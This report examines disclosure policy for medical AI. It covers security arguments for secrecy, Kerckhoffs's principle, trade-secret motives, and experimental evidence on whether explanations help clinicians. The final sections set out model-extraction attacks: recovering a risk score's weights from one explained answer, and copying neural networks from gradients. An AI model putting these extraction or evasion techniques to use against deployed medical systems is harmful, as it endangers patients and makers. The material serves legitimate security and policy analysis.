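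An attack on a shared model can also harm many patients at once. Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, in *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices*, point out that an attacker could damage the model or online service that many devices depend on, instead of a single device or hospital network. The resulting errors might include wrong prescriptions or the wrong choice of surgery. Hospitals that buy the same product also usually run the same weights, so an altered scan that causes an error in one copy will probably cause an error in the others.

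The same three legal scholars warn that an attacker could rebuild a model from its answers, then search the copy for weaknesses or sell it to a competitor. They knew of no real case of this, or of anyone successfully poisoning a medical AI system's training data, but they caution that an attack may already have happened undetected.

Device makers have made the need-to-know argument most directly about software components. When the FDA first considered requiring a bill of materials, the trade association AdvaMed warned that criminals could use a public database of these lists to learn which software a device runs, according to MedTech Dive's *What's in a connected medical device*. AdvaMed wanted only authorised users to have access. Those users would include hospitals, which can use the list to spot out-of-date software before buying a device, according to guidance on the website of PMDA,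 Japan's device regulator.

The principles the FDA issued with Canada and Britain are compatible with this approach, since they call for appropriate information to reach "relevant audiences", not everyone.

### AAMI CR515

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) writes standards for medical devices. Its 2025 report, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (CR515), is the industry's main guide to attacks on medical AI.

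The consensus report grew out of a workshop that AAMI held in late 2023. Pat Baird of the manufacturer Philips, who co-chaired the association's AI committee, said a conference talk had convinced him of the danger. Researchers had changed 13 pixels in a photograph of a cat, and the software then identified it as a toaster, with more confidence than before. The committee chose to write a consensus report because it could finish one sooner than a full standard (AAMI, 2026).

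CR515 covers only the threats that machine learning creates or changes, and supplements a more general AAMI standard on managing security risks, according to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*. It lists 15 types of threat, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. They include poisoning, evasion, tampering with a model's output, and membership inference, which the FDA's 2025 draft does not name.

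The FDA added CR515 to its list of recognised standards in an update that took effect in February 2026 (Arnett, 2026). Makers can now cite it in their applications, but they don't have to follow it. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, has seen a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including some about products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port.

Espinosa, whose company sells security services to device makers, writes in *AAMI CR515:2025* that CR515 treats the model, its weights, its datasets and the software that runs it as assets to protect. That supports tight control of model internals, but it doesn't settle what a clinician should see. None of these accounts of CR515 describes it as advising makers to explain less. A maker that follows CR515 would probably write down more about its model, because it has to list its assets before assessing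 the threats to them.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The case against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Another was that users must be able to change the key easily. In the modern version, a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

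Anyone can read the full specification of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. Its shortest keys are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 different keys. A computer that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. If someone steals a key, its owner can immediately generate a new one and keep using the same cipher.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that attackers know how a system works, but they don't have to publish the design. A company can keep its design confidential as an extra layer of protection, as long as the system would remain secure after a leak. A product that would become dangerous if its documentation leaked does not meet this standard.

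### Whether a trained model has a key

Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the real keys in a medical AI product, such as staff passwords, the encryption keys for patient data, and the signing key that proves an update came from the maker. The weights are the closest thing to a key in the model itself, but they work poorly as one.

One problem with relying on secrecy is that a model's weights leak through ordinary use. An attacker who intercepts messages encrypted with a good cipher learns practically nothing about the key, but a model's answers are useful only because they depend on its weights. Someone who could query the deterioration score from the first section could work out the whole formula from four invented patients, without seeing any explanations. The average patient's probability gives the constant, −2, and raising each input by 1 in turn gives the three weights. Copying a deep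 network takes far more queries, and the copy is usually approximate.

An approximate copy may be enough, though. A model with slightly different weights gives nearly the same answers, whereas a cipher key with one wrong digit leaves the message unreadable. Biasin and colleagues cite research in which inputs designed to fool one model sometimes fooled others too, although there were limits to how well this worked.

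Weights are also hard to replace. Petitcolas concludes that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and its owner should be able to replace them easily. A large network has millions of weights, identical in every hospital that uses it, and changing them means retraining and retesting the model. Even a network retrained on the same data may keep the same weakness.

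The comparison with ciphers supports both sides. If weights are poor secrets, makers shouldn't rely on hiding them to keep patients safe. But publishing a model's weights is riskier than publishing a cipher's design, because the cipher's key stays secret and nothing comparable protects the model. Kerckhoffs's principle is still a sensible goal for designers of medical AI, but it doesn't show that existing models would stay safe if everyone could inspect them.

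How close a maker can get to that goal depends on the attack. Differential privacy comes closest, because it limits what anyone can learn about one patient's record, even an attacker who has the weights and knows the method for adding noise, as long as the random noise itself stays secret. Developers can train a model on altered inputs to resist evasion, but this usually provides no comparable guarantee. Nothing can prevent copying once the weights leak, because the attacker already has the model.

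### Whether outside scrutiny finds flaws sooner

Supporters of open design also argue that flaws are found sooner when more people can look for them. Cryptographers publish new ciphers and invite colleagues to break them before anyone relies on them. Biasin and colleagues similarly believe that "only rigorous testing" can reveal weaknesses in medical devices, though a maker or regulator could do that testing privately.

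In the United States, copyright law has sometimes hindered independent testing. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts people from bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted software, including the software in medical devices. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. According to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *DMCA Anti-Circumvention Exemption Comments (2014-15)* (2015), a coalition of four medical device researchers petitioned in November 2014 for an exemption to let researchers examine a device's source code and outputs for safety and security problems.

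The Copyright Office and the Librarian of Congress then granted an exemption for security research. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2016), a digital-rights group, welcomed it but called it "a temporary fix", worried that section 1201 could still discourage researchers from work that makes devices more secure.

The COVID-19 X-ray study offers some support for outside scrutiny of medical AI, because DeGrave and colleagues exposed the networks' shortcut using public images, without access to anyone else's model weights. Outsiders may therefore be able to find serious faults from good documentation of the data, which is far less sensitive than the model's internals. But the shortcut was a safety problem, and the study doesn't show that outsiders are as good at finding weaknesses an attacker would exploit.

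Public scrutiny would probably improve medical AI less than it improves ciphers. Cryptographers concentrate on a few widely used ciphers, whereas most of the many authorised AI devices would attract few volunteers. Flaws in medical AI are also harder to repair. In ordinary software, a researcher can often identify the faulty lines of code for the maker to correct. But an altered scan that fools a network is one of a huge number of such scans, and no single line of code is at fault. Telling the maker privately before publishing helps only if the maker can do something about the flaw.

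### Security and trade secrecy

A maker may also withhold information to keep it from competitors. This can be legitimate, but it is a separate reason from security, and the same refusal can serve both purposes.

Two trade associations gave other reasons in their comments on the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) urged the agency to move away from "excessive transparency of training data" and towards testing how products perform in use, "while protecting proprietary information". It did not claim that transparency would help attackers. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association wanted the FDA to remove material that duplicated its other guidance, and gave the cybersecurity section as an example (Eglovitch, 2025, *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance on managing AI-enabled medical devices*). The American Medical Association,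 which represents doctors, welcomed the draft's "enhanced transparency".

AdvaMed combined the two motives in its comments on another FDA draft. *Stakeholders request tweaks to FDA's device cybersecurity guidance* (Hayes, 2024) reports that AdvaMed called security measures "often proprietary" and said companies do not publish them the way they publish clinical results. The FDA wanted makers to consider how security risks had changed since an older, comparable device. AdvaMed objected that a company can't easily do this if a competitor made the older device and keeps its security measures private.

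The dispute over repairs shows how a security claim can fail when a regulator examines it. Independent repair companies sometimes have to bypass a device's digital locks, which requires an exemption from section 1201. Kerwin (2024), general counsel of the trade association IAMERS, reports in *FDA issues letter supporting continuation of DMCA exemption for repair of medical devices* that the FDA supported renewing the exemption in June 2024, but only for diagnosis, maintenance and repair, not for modifying devices. The manufacturers' associations AdvaMed and MITA had argued that the exemption conflicted with federal policy on device security. According to Kerwin, the head of the Copyright Office noted that the FDA did not share opponents' view that the exemption would jeopardise device safety.

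Patients have raised the same suspicion. RAPS reported that one person with diabetes asked the FDA not to let manufacturers "use cybersecurity as a pretense" for blocking patients' access to their own devices, and that other comments used the same wording.

One way to test a maker's motive for withholding information is to ask whether it would share the information with a regulator in confidence. This adds little security risk if the regulator protects the information well, so a maker that refuses is probably not worried mainly about attackers. Some device firms asked the FDA to drop its recommendation that they document cybersecurity in their applications, according to Citeline's *FDA Proposal For Cybersecurity Info In Pre-market Submissions Generates Debate*. Security groups wanted the agency to require such documents for every device. The firms may have wanted to avoid the cost. Ludvigsen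 (2023), in *The Role of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Regulation*, writes that developers have tended to do the minimum on cybersecurity, while governments want more than manufacturers want to pay for.

The test works in only one direction, however. The FDA protects trade secrets as well, so a maker that is worried only about competitors could also agree to confidential disclosure. Two further questions help to separate the motives:

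- **Can the maker name the attack?** A competitor might like to know what a company paid radiologists to label its images, but that figure would not help anyone fool the model.
- **Does the maker protect the same information elsewhere?** Espinosa writes that companies often ship weights inside devices with less protection than the surrounding software. A company that does this, yet refuses on security grounds to tell a hospital where its training data came from, is not being consistent.

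### The factual questions in dispute

Both positions allow a regulator to see the whole model, and both keep passwords and encryption keys secret. Where they differ, much of the disagreement is about facts, and the answers may not be the same for a manual, a feature attribution and a set of weights:

- How much does a disclosed detail add to what an attacker could learn by querying the product? If the answers alone are enough to copy or fool a model, withholding its documentation achieves little.
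- How long can a maker keep the detail secret? Weights on the maker's own server are easier to guard than weights inside a machine that a hospital may later resell.
- Do outsiders find faults that the maker and the regulator miss, and can the maker correct them before someone exploits them?
- How many people are able and willing to attack a medical model? The lack of known cases might mean that there are few attackers, or that hospitals fail to notice attacks.
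- Does the disclosure improve care? If an explanation on the screen prevents many clinical errors, it may justify some security risk, but if it prevents none, even a small risk is a reason to leave it out.

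## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations help clinicians make better decisions, most of them with medical images. AI advice often changes what clinicians decide, but adding an explanation usually makes little further difference to their accuracy. Some recent experiments found accuracy gains of about three to seven percentage points. Explanations raise clinicians' trust and confidence more reliably than their accuracy, and the common kinds of explanation have rarely helped clinicians notice that the AI is wrong.

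### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares clinicians working alone, clinicians who see only the AI's answer, and clinicians who see the answer with an explanation. Without the second group, nobody can tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from the answer.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time unaided, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map could easily be chance.

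The test also needs cases in which the AI is wrong. The accuracy of clinicians who use an AI system is

accuracy = p · r + (1 − p) · w

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, r is the clinicians' accuracy on those cases, and w is their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and clinicians who see only its answers have r = 90 percent and w = 50 percent. Their overall accuracy is 86 percent. Now add an explanation that simply makes them more inclined to agree, so that r rises to 95 percent and w falls to 30 percent. Overall accuracy rises to 88.5 percent, although the clinicians now miss more of the AI's mistakes.

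If the AI were wrong in half of the test cases, the same explanation would lower clinicians' accuracy from 70 to 62.5 percent. An experimenter can make an explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing the share of cases the AI gets wrong, so studies need to report r and w separately. Measuring over-reliance also requires knowing how clinicians would have answered without the AI, because some would have made the same mistake anyway.

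Some experiments include no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct, a limitation its authors acknowledge. Such experiments cannot distinguish a display that helps clinicians think from one that makes them agree with everything.

A stricter check is to falsify the explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the contributions that the software had assigned to each of a patient's features, then showed clinicians the scrambled explanations in ten cases without telling them about the change. Clinicians who respond to a scrambled explanation just as they do to a real one are probably not using its content.

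### Trust, confidence and accuracy

Many studies skip these comparisons and ask clinicians whether they like the explanation. About two fifths of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed were expert inspections or opinion surveys, which did not measure whether explanations changed a diagnosis. The results for opinions look much better than the results for safety:

| What the study measured | Studies that measured it directly | Studies with a positive result |
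|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians found the explanation useful | 22 | 20 |
| Whether they found it understandable | 33 | 25 |
| Whether they trusted the AI more | 33 | 24 |
| Whether their decisions improved | 34 | 23 |
| Whether it protected them from the AI's mistakes | 6 | 2 |

Explanations do not always increase clinicians' trust either. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reviewed seven imaging studies. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

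More trust helps patients only when the AI is reliable. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that a well-designed explanation may partly make up for the trust an AI system loses by being unreliable. Manufacturers might welcome this effect, even though doctors should distrust an unreliable system.

In an experiment on skin cancer diagnosis, adding explanations to an AI's answers increased clinicians' trust in the AI but not their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that names the features dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole, and outlines them on the image. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with both the answer and its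 explanation.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas that clinicians caught and the share of harmless moles they correctly cleared. It was 66.2 percent for clinicians alone (95 percent confidence interval 63.8 to 68.7), 72.3 percent with the AI's answer (70.2 to 74.3) and 73.2 percent with both the answer and an explanation (71.0 to 75.3). The 0.9-point gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

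Yet the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 percent (9 to 16) and their trust in the system by about 18 percent (14 to 22). The clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often. When it was wrong, they agreed with it 67.9 percent of the time, up from 63 percent without explanations, although this increase could be due to chance (interval −1.2 to 10.9 points). The display also showed when the system had low confidence in its answer, but this made no difference to the clinicians' trust, which averaged 6.95 when the system's confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low.

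Clinicians also seem to be poor judges of whether an explanation has influenced them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor saw 16 of 24 patients. Depending on the patient, the screen showed no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of the inputs that had mattered most.

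The AI suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without advice, and by 85 when an explanation was added. For the blood-pressure drug, the shift was the same with or without the explanation. The doctors rated the explanations at only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained advice. Experts don't agree on the best doses for such patients, so the experiment measured how much the advice changed prescriptions and could not show whether it improved them.

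Clinicians' own reports of whether they understand an explanation can be unreliable. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists, who often thought they understood the AI's displays better than they did.

### Accuracy with and without the explanation

The melanoma researchers later ran a second experiment, in which explanations did improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 79.9 percent (77.0 to 82.6) with the AI's answer alone and 82.7 percent (80.3 to 85.0) with the explanation added. The 2.8-point gain equals slightly less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

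The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference between their two experiments. The second showed only the explanation the system was most confident about, while the first showed all of them, including doubtful ones. In the second, the dermatologists also no longer had to rate their trust and confidence as they worked, and the AI was more accurate.

However, the dermatologists saw every image first without the explanation and then again with it, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. The researchers think this unlikely, because studies of radiologists suggest that doctors rarely remember individual images. The experiment also had no stage in which the dermatologists worked without AI.

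*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* avoided the problem of repeated images by comparing separate groups of radiologists, who looked for lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy was 4.7 points higher (1.1 to 8.3) in the group given explanations. Both groups detected 90.4 percent of the disease, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms.

| Task | Source | Accuracy with AI answer alone | Accuracy with explanation added | Difference in points |
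|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, first experiment | Chanda and colleagues | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9, not significant |
| Melanoma, second experiment | Chanda and colleagues | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 |
| Lesions on chest X-rays | *Explainable AI improves task performance* | 79.1% | 83.8% | 4.7 |
| Brain scans | Ud Din and colleagues | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8, not significant |

Explanations can also reduce clinicians' accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 clinicians assessed breast images with increasingly detailed displays, from a simple AI result to maps of the tumour with confidence scores. The clinicians were most accurate with the simplest display and found the detailed ones harder to understand. In another experiment, colour-coded saliency maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedic specialists.

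The review counts 23 of 34 studies on clinical decisions as positive. That count is too favourable to explanations because it includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, nearly all of which came from the prediction. Ud Din and colleagues recognise the problem, noting that in the most rigorous studies saliency maps often add nothing measurable to the AI's answer. They could not combine the studies into one average effect because the tasks, explanations and measurements differed too much.

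### When the AI is wrong

The strongest argument for showing clinicians explanations is that explanations give them a way to catch the AI's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with deliberately biased models. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital clinicians, reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician judged whether the cause of acute respiratory failure in nine written cases was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

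Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above baseline when an ordinary model supplied both predictions and image explanations. That gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. Predictions from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. In this direct test, explanations did not provide the safeguard their supporters expect on these cases.

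The kind of explanation can matter a great deal when the AI is right. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians received advice from a simulated AI system that read chest X-rays. Each physician saw eight patients, and the advice was correct for six and incorrect for two. Roughly half of the physicians were given a local explanation, a box on the X-ray marking the area behind the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own. The experimenters called this a global explanation because it illustrated how the system recognised that disease in general.

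| AI advice | Physicians' accuracy with a marked area | Physicians' accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Only the difference for correct advice was statistically significant. With either explanation, physicians who received wrong advice reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. Physicians also accepted advice faster when they saw a marked area, whether or not the advice was right, so the marked areas may have helped mainly by making them quicker to agree. Three radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the examples by hand, so the explanations were probably better than real software would produce. Because no group saw the advice without an explanation, the experiment cannot show that either kind was better than none.

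Ud Din and colleagues cite a larger experiment on the same weakness, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

One reason may be that doctors do not turn to the explanation when they need it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Ud Din and colleagues tracked where doctors looked while treating six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, using a mannequin. They report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

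The findings on wrong advice are less certain than those on overall accuracy, because most experiments include few cases where the advice is wrong. Suppose clinicians follow wrong advice 63 percent of the time and an explanation changes that to 68 percent. By the usual sample-size formula, an experiment would need about 1,400 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if each clinician makes several of the decisions. The experiment with 220 physicians had 429 such decisions in total, so it could have missed a small harm or a small benefit.

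### Written reasons from language models

Language models write explanations in ordinary sentences, which a doctor may find easier to assess than a coloured map. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a medical journal's quiz, using a short description and one or two scans per case. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. The first worked without AI. The second saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw a single GPT-4 diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

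The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the group without AI (5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). This is the most encouraging evidence so far for explaining single results, but it does not isolate the effect of reading the reasons.

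Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. Its diagnoses were right in 80 percent of the cases with reasoning and 75 percent without, and that one extra correct case out of 20 could by itself raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for the reasoning. But they found no significant effect when they kept only the cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct or incorrect in every format, though they point out that this also removed the cases in which AI support made the most difference. The advantage over the plain diagnosis was also not significant at the usual threshold once they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills.

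Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, but not in comparison with the plain answer:

| Model's output | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 25.0% or 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses with short justifications | 63.3% or 80.0% |
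| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

Where the table gives two figures, the first is for cases where the accompanying text was correct and the second is for cases where it was incorrect. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. They accepted correct diagnoses more often, particularly when the text contained a mistake (94.0 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for those who saw the plain answer). These comparisons are rough because the groups did not see wrong advice on exactly the same cases.

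The list did surprisingly badly, given that doctors routinely draw up such lists themselves. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. Radiologists in all three AI groups rated the help about equally useful, which is another reason not to rely on such ratings.

GPT-4 is also an old model by late-2026 standards, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. The more accurate the model, the more doctors gain by simply agreeing with it, and GPT-4 alone already did better than any group of radiologists in this experiment. But the remaining mistakes still matter to patients, and the experiment gives little reason to think that written explanations would help doctors find them.

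### Checking an answer and being persuaded by it

An explanation can help a clinician catch a mistake if it contains something to compare with the patient. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has a grey pattern can look for the pattern. A saliency map gives a radiologist much less to check, since it shows only which parts of the image most affected the network's output.

For this reason, Ud Din and colleagues favour concept-based explanations, which name medical features as the melanoma system does, and example-based explanations, which show similar past cases or counterfactuals. In one study, 16 clinicians saw similar cases instead of a saliency map, and accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. In another, ten clinicians who saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis became more accurate, and their trust matched the AI's performance more closely.

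The evidence comparing types of explanation is still weak. In the largest study of counterfactuals, 118 participants preferred them to two kinds of feature attribution, but none were medical experts. In one study of prostate scans, ten radiologists disliked attribution maps and detected no more lesions with them. In another, seven radiologists scored scans more accurately with interactive, concept-based explanations. The two studies also differed in design, so the type of explanation may not account for the different results.

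In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists tried several displays for staging cancer, which means judging how far it has spread. They said one display let them verify individual lesions and so find local errors, but did not let them check how the system had combined the lesions into a stage. They most trusted another display, which followed their own clinical reasoning.

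Confirming that an explanation is true does not confirm that the answer is right. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations and found that correct explanations misled users into agreeing with the AI when its answer was wrong. For example, a system might correctly describe a cloudy area in the lung but name the wrong disease. A doctor who sees the cloudy area may take it as confirmation of the diagnosis. Explanations with many inaccuracies did harm when the AI was right. Users did better when a correct answer came with a correct explanation and a wrong answer came with a visibly faulty one.

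That result complicates the aim of making explanations more accurate. An explanation could describe the model's workings perfectly and contain only true statements about the patient, yet still accompany a wrong diagnosis. To warn clinicians of the error, it would have to show where the model went wrong.

Sometimes the mere presence of an explanation seems to persuade people. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which people moved further towards the AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. They also cite a study of software that recommends psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately bad recommendations.

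### Experience and time pressure

The evidence does not show whether specialists gain more or less from explanations than other clinicians. They may gain less because they already know what to look for, or more because they can judge whether an explanation makes sense. In the first melanoma experiment, clinicians with more experience of examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely did so had the largest fall in accuracy when explanations appeared. The second experiment found no link with experience, but it measured experience by years in dermatology rather than by how often the doctors used the technique.

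In the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, when the advice was correct, marked areas helped non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and helped radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The experimenters suggest that non-radiologists were swayed by a precise box shown with high confidence, while radiologists were especially sceptical of a typical example shown with low confidence. This was one of many comparisons in the experiment, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs different displays for different doctors.

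The effect of time pressure is even less clear, because none of these experiments gave the same explanation to clinicians with and without a deadline. Explanations did take attention in the second melanoma experiment. When dermatologists agreed with the AI, their eyes rested on an average of 16.7 points per image with explanations and 14.2 without. When they disagreed, the averages were 22.7 and 19.6. But Nagendran and colleagues found no significant difference in the time doctors took to prescribe. The physicians who saw marked areas on chest X-rays also spent less time on the advice than those who saw typical examples.

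Saving time is a benefit only if clinicians still examine the patient's data properly. The physicians who decided faster with marked areas also did so when the advice was wrong. It is therefore plausible, as the FDA holds, that clinicians in an emergency may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation, but these experiments neither confirm this nor show how long a useful review would take.

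### Use in hospitals

Most of the evidence comes from computer-based studies in which clinicians know that their mistakes cannot harm a patient. Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place during real or nearly real care. In one, 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with heat maps as they read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. Another study, at three centres, reported a significant improvement in diagnosis. A third recorded clinicians' opinions of the display, and the 46 participants, from six hospitals, found explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans useful in about three quarters of cases.

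Realistic simulations can provide some of the missing evidence. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors examined simulated patients and wrote a prescription before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. They changed the prescription in 105 of 228 trials, or 46 percent (40 to 52). Recording both decisions shows which changes followed the advice. A simulation also lets researchers give unsafe advice without endangering anyone, but it cannot show what happens to real patients.

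Ud Din and colleagues found no study that measured whether patients fared better when their clinicians saw explanations. More accurate diagnosis should often help, but some corrected diagnoses would not change the treatment, and an extra false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A hospital could measure the effect on patients by randomly assigning wards to use the same AI system with or without explanations, then comparing missed diagnoses, complications and deaths. The difference in accuracy is likely to be small, so the trial would need very many patients.

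The review also found no study of how clinicians' use of explanations changes over months. Doctors might learn which explanations signal a mistake, or they might stop reading them. They might also lose some diagnostic skill by relying on the display. A one-hour experiment cannot show which of these happens. The review covers only imaging, so even less is known about explanations of risk scores and treatment advice in everyday use.

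## What explanations reveal about patient records and the model

A product's explanations can help a competitor copy the model, or help an insurer learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data. How much they help depends on how the developers trained the model and on what a user can submit to it.

### Why an explanation carries more information

A risk score is one number, and an on-off alarm reveals even less. A feature attribution has one number for every input, so an explained answer from the deterioration score contains four numbers instead of one. A full saliency map for an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000 numbers.

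An explanation can also reveal how the model's output varies between patients. The answer alone gives the output for one patient. A gradient shows how that output would change with small changes to each input, so it can be used to predict the answers for similar patients without querying the model. A counterfactual gives input values at which the answer changes.

An attacker who can see exact scores but no explanations can still estimate the gradient by slightly changing each input in turn and querying the model again, which takes one extra query per input. Explanations of this kind therefore mostly reduce the number of queries an attack needs, rather than making new attacks possible. The exception is an explanation that draws directly on the training records.

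Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They point out that a service can keep its weights secret and still return gradients, so calling it "black-box" says little about how exposed it is. To isolate what an explanation contributes, they recommend calculating

Δ = M(answer and explanation) − M(answer alone)

where M is the attack's success, and the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries stay the same. Many studies change the attack method at the same time as they add the explanation, which makes explanations look more dangerous than they are.

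### Copying the deterioration score

Copying the deterioration score from bare probabilities takes four queries, as explained earlier. Now suppose the screen also shows the gradient of the probability. For a score of this type, the gradient for input i is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight. The example patient has a probability p of about 0.846, so p(1 − p) is about 0.131. The gradient is therefore about (0.065, 0.157, 0.104) for age, lactate and heart rate.

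The attacker can see p, so they can calculate 0.131. Dividing the gradient by it gives weights of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8. Converting p back to log-odds gives z = 1.7. The three inputs contribute 3.7, so the constant must be −2, and the attacker has recovered the whole model from one explained answer.

Saving three queries makes little practical difference, but the saving grows with the number of inputs. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) applies the same formula to a one-layer network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels, where one answer with an explanation provides as much information about the model as 784 answers without one.

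The calculation gets harder if the model isn't linear. With the extra term 0.6 · lactate · heart rate, the slopes for one patient no longer hold for others. An attacker who knew the formula's form would have five unknowns to find, and would need two answers with explanations or five without.

### Copying a neural network

Milli and colleagues worked out how to copy a network with one hidden layer exactly. The network computes

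f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

where each of the h terms is a hidden unit, which is off for some inputs and on for others. As long as no unit switches, the network behaves like a linear score and its gradient stays the same. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps by exactly that unit's weights (up to a sign).

The attacker picks a line through the space of possible inputs and repeatedly halves the search interval to find a jump in the gradient. Subtracting the gradients on either side of the jump gives one unit's weights. The attacker repeats this for every unit, then uses a few more queries to find the signs. For a network with h units, the number of queries grows roughly as h log h, regardless of the number of input features. If the model returns only answers, without gradients, the number grows at least as fast as h times the number of input features. The proof covers only this simple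 design and requires that no unit's weights be a combination of the others'.

For more realistic networks, the researchers trained a copy to match both the answers and the gradients of the original. Copying a small convolutional network for handwritten digits to 95 percent accuracy took 10 answers with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For small colour photographs, the same design took 100 with gradients and 10,000 without. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of only about ten. Using SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy versions of the image, made practically no difference.

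Random noise also worked, which matters because an outsider may have no suitable scans to submit. The copy of the digit network was 84 percent accurate after 10 answers to noise images with explanations, compared with 71 percent after 10,000 answers without explanations.

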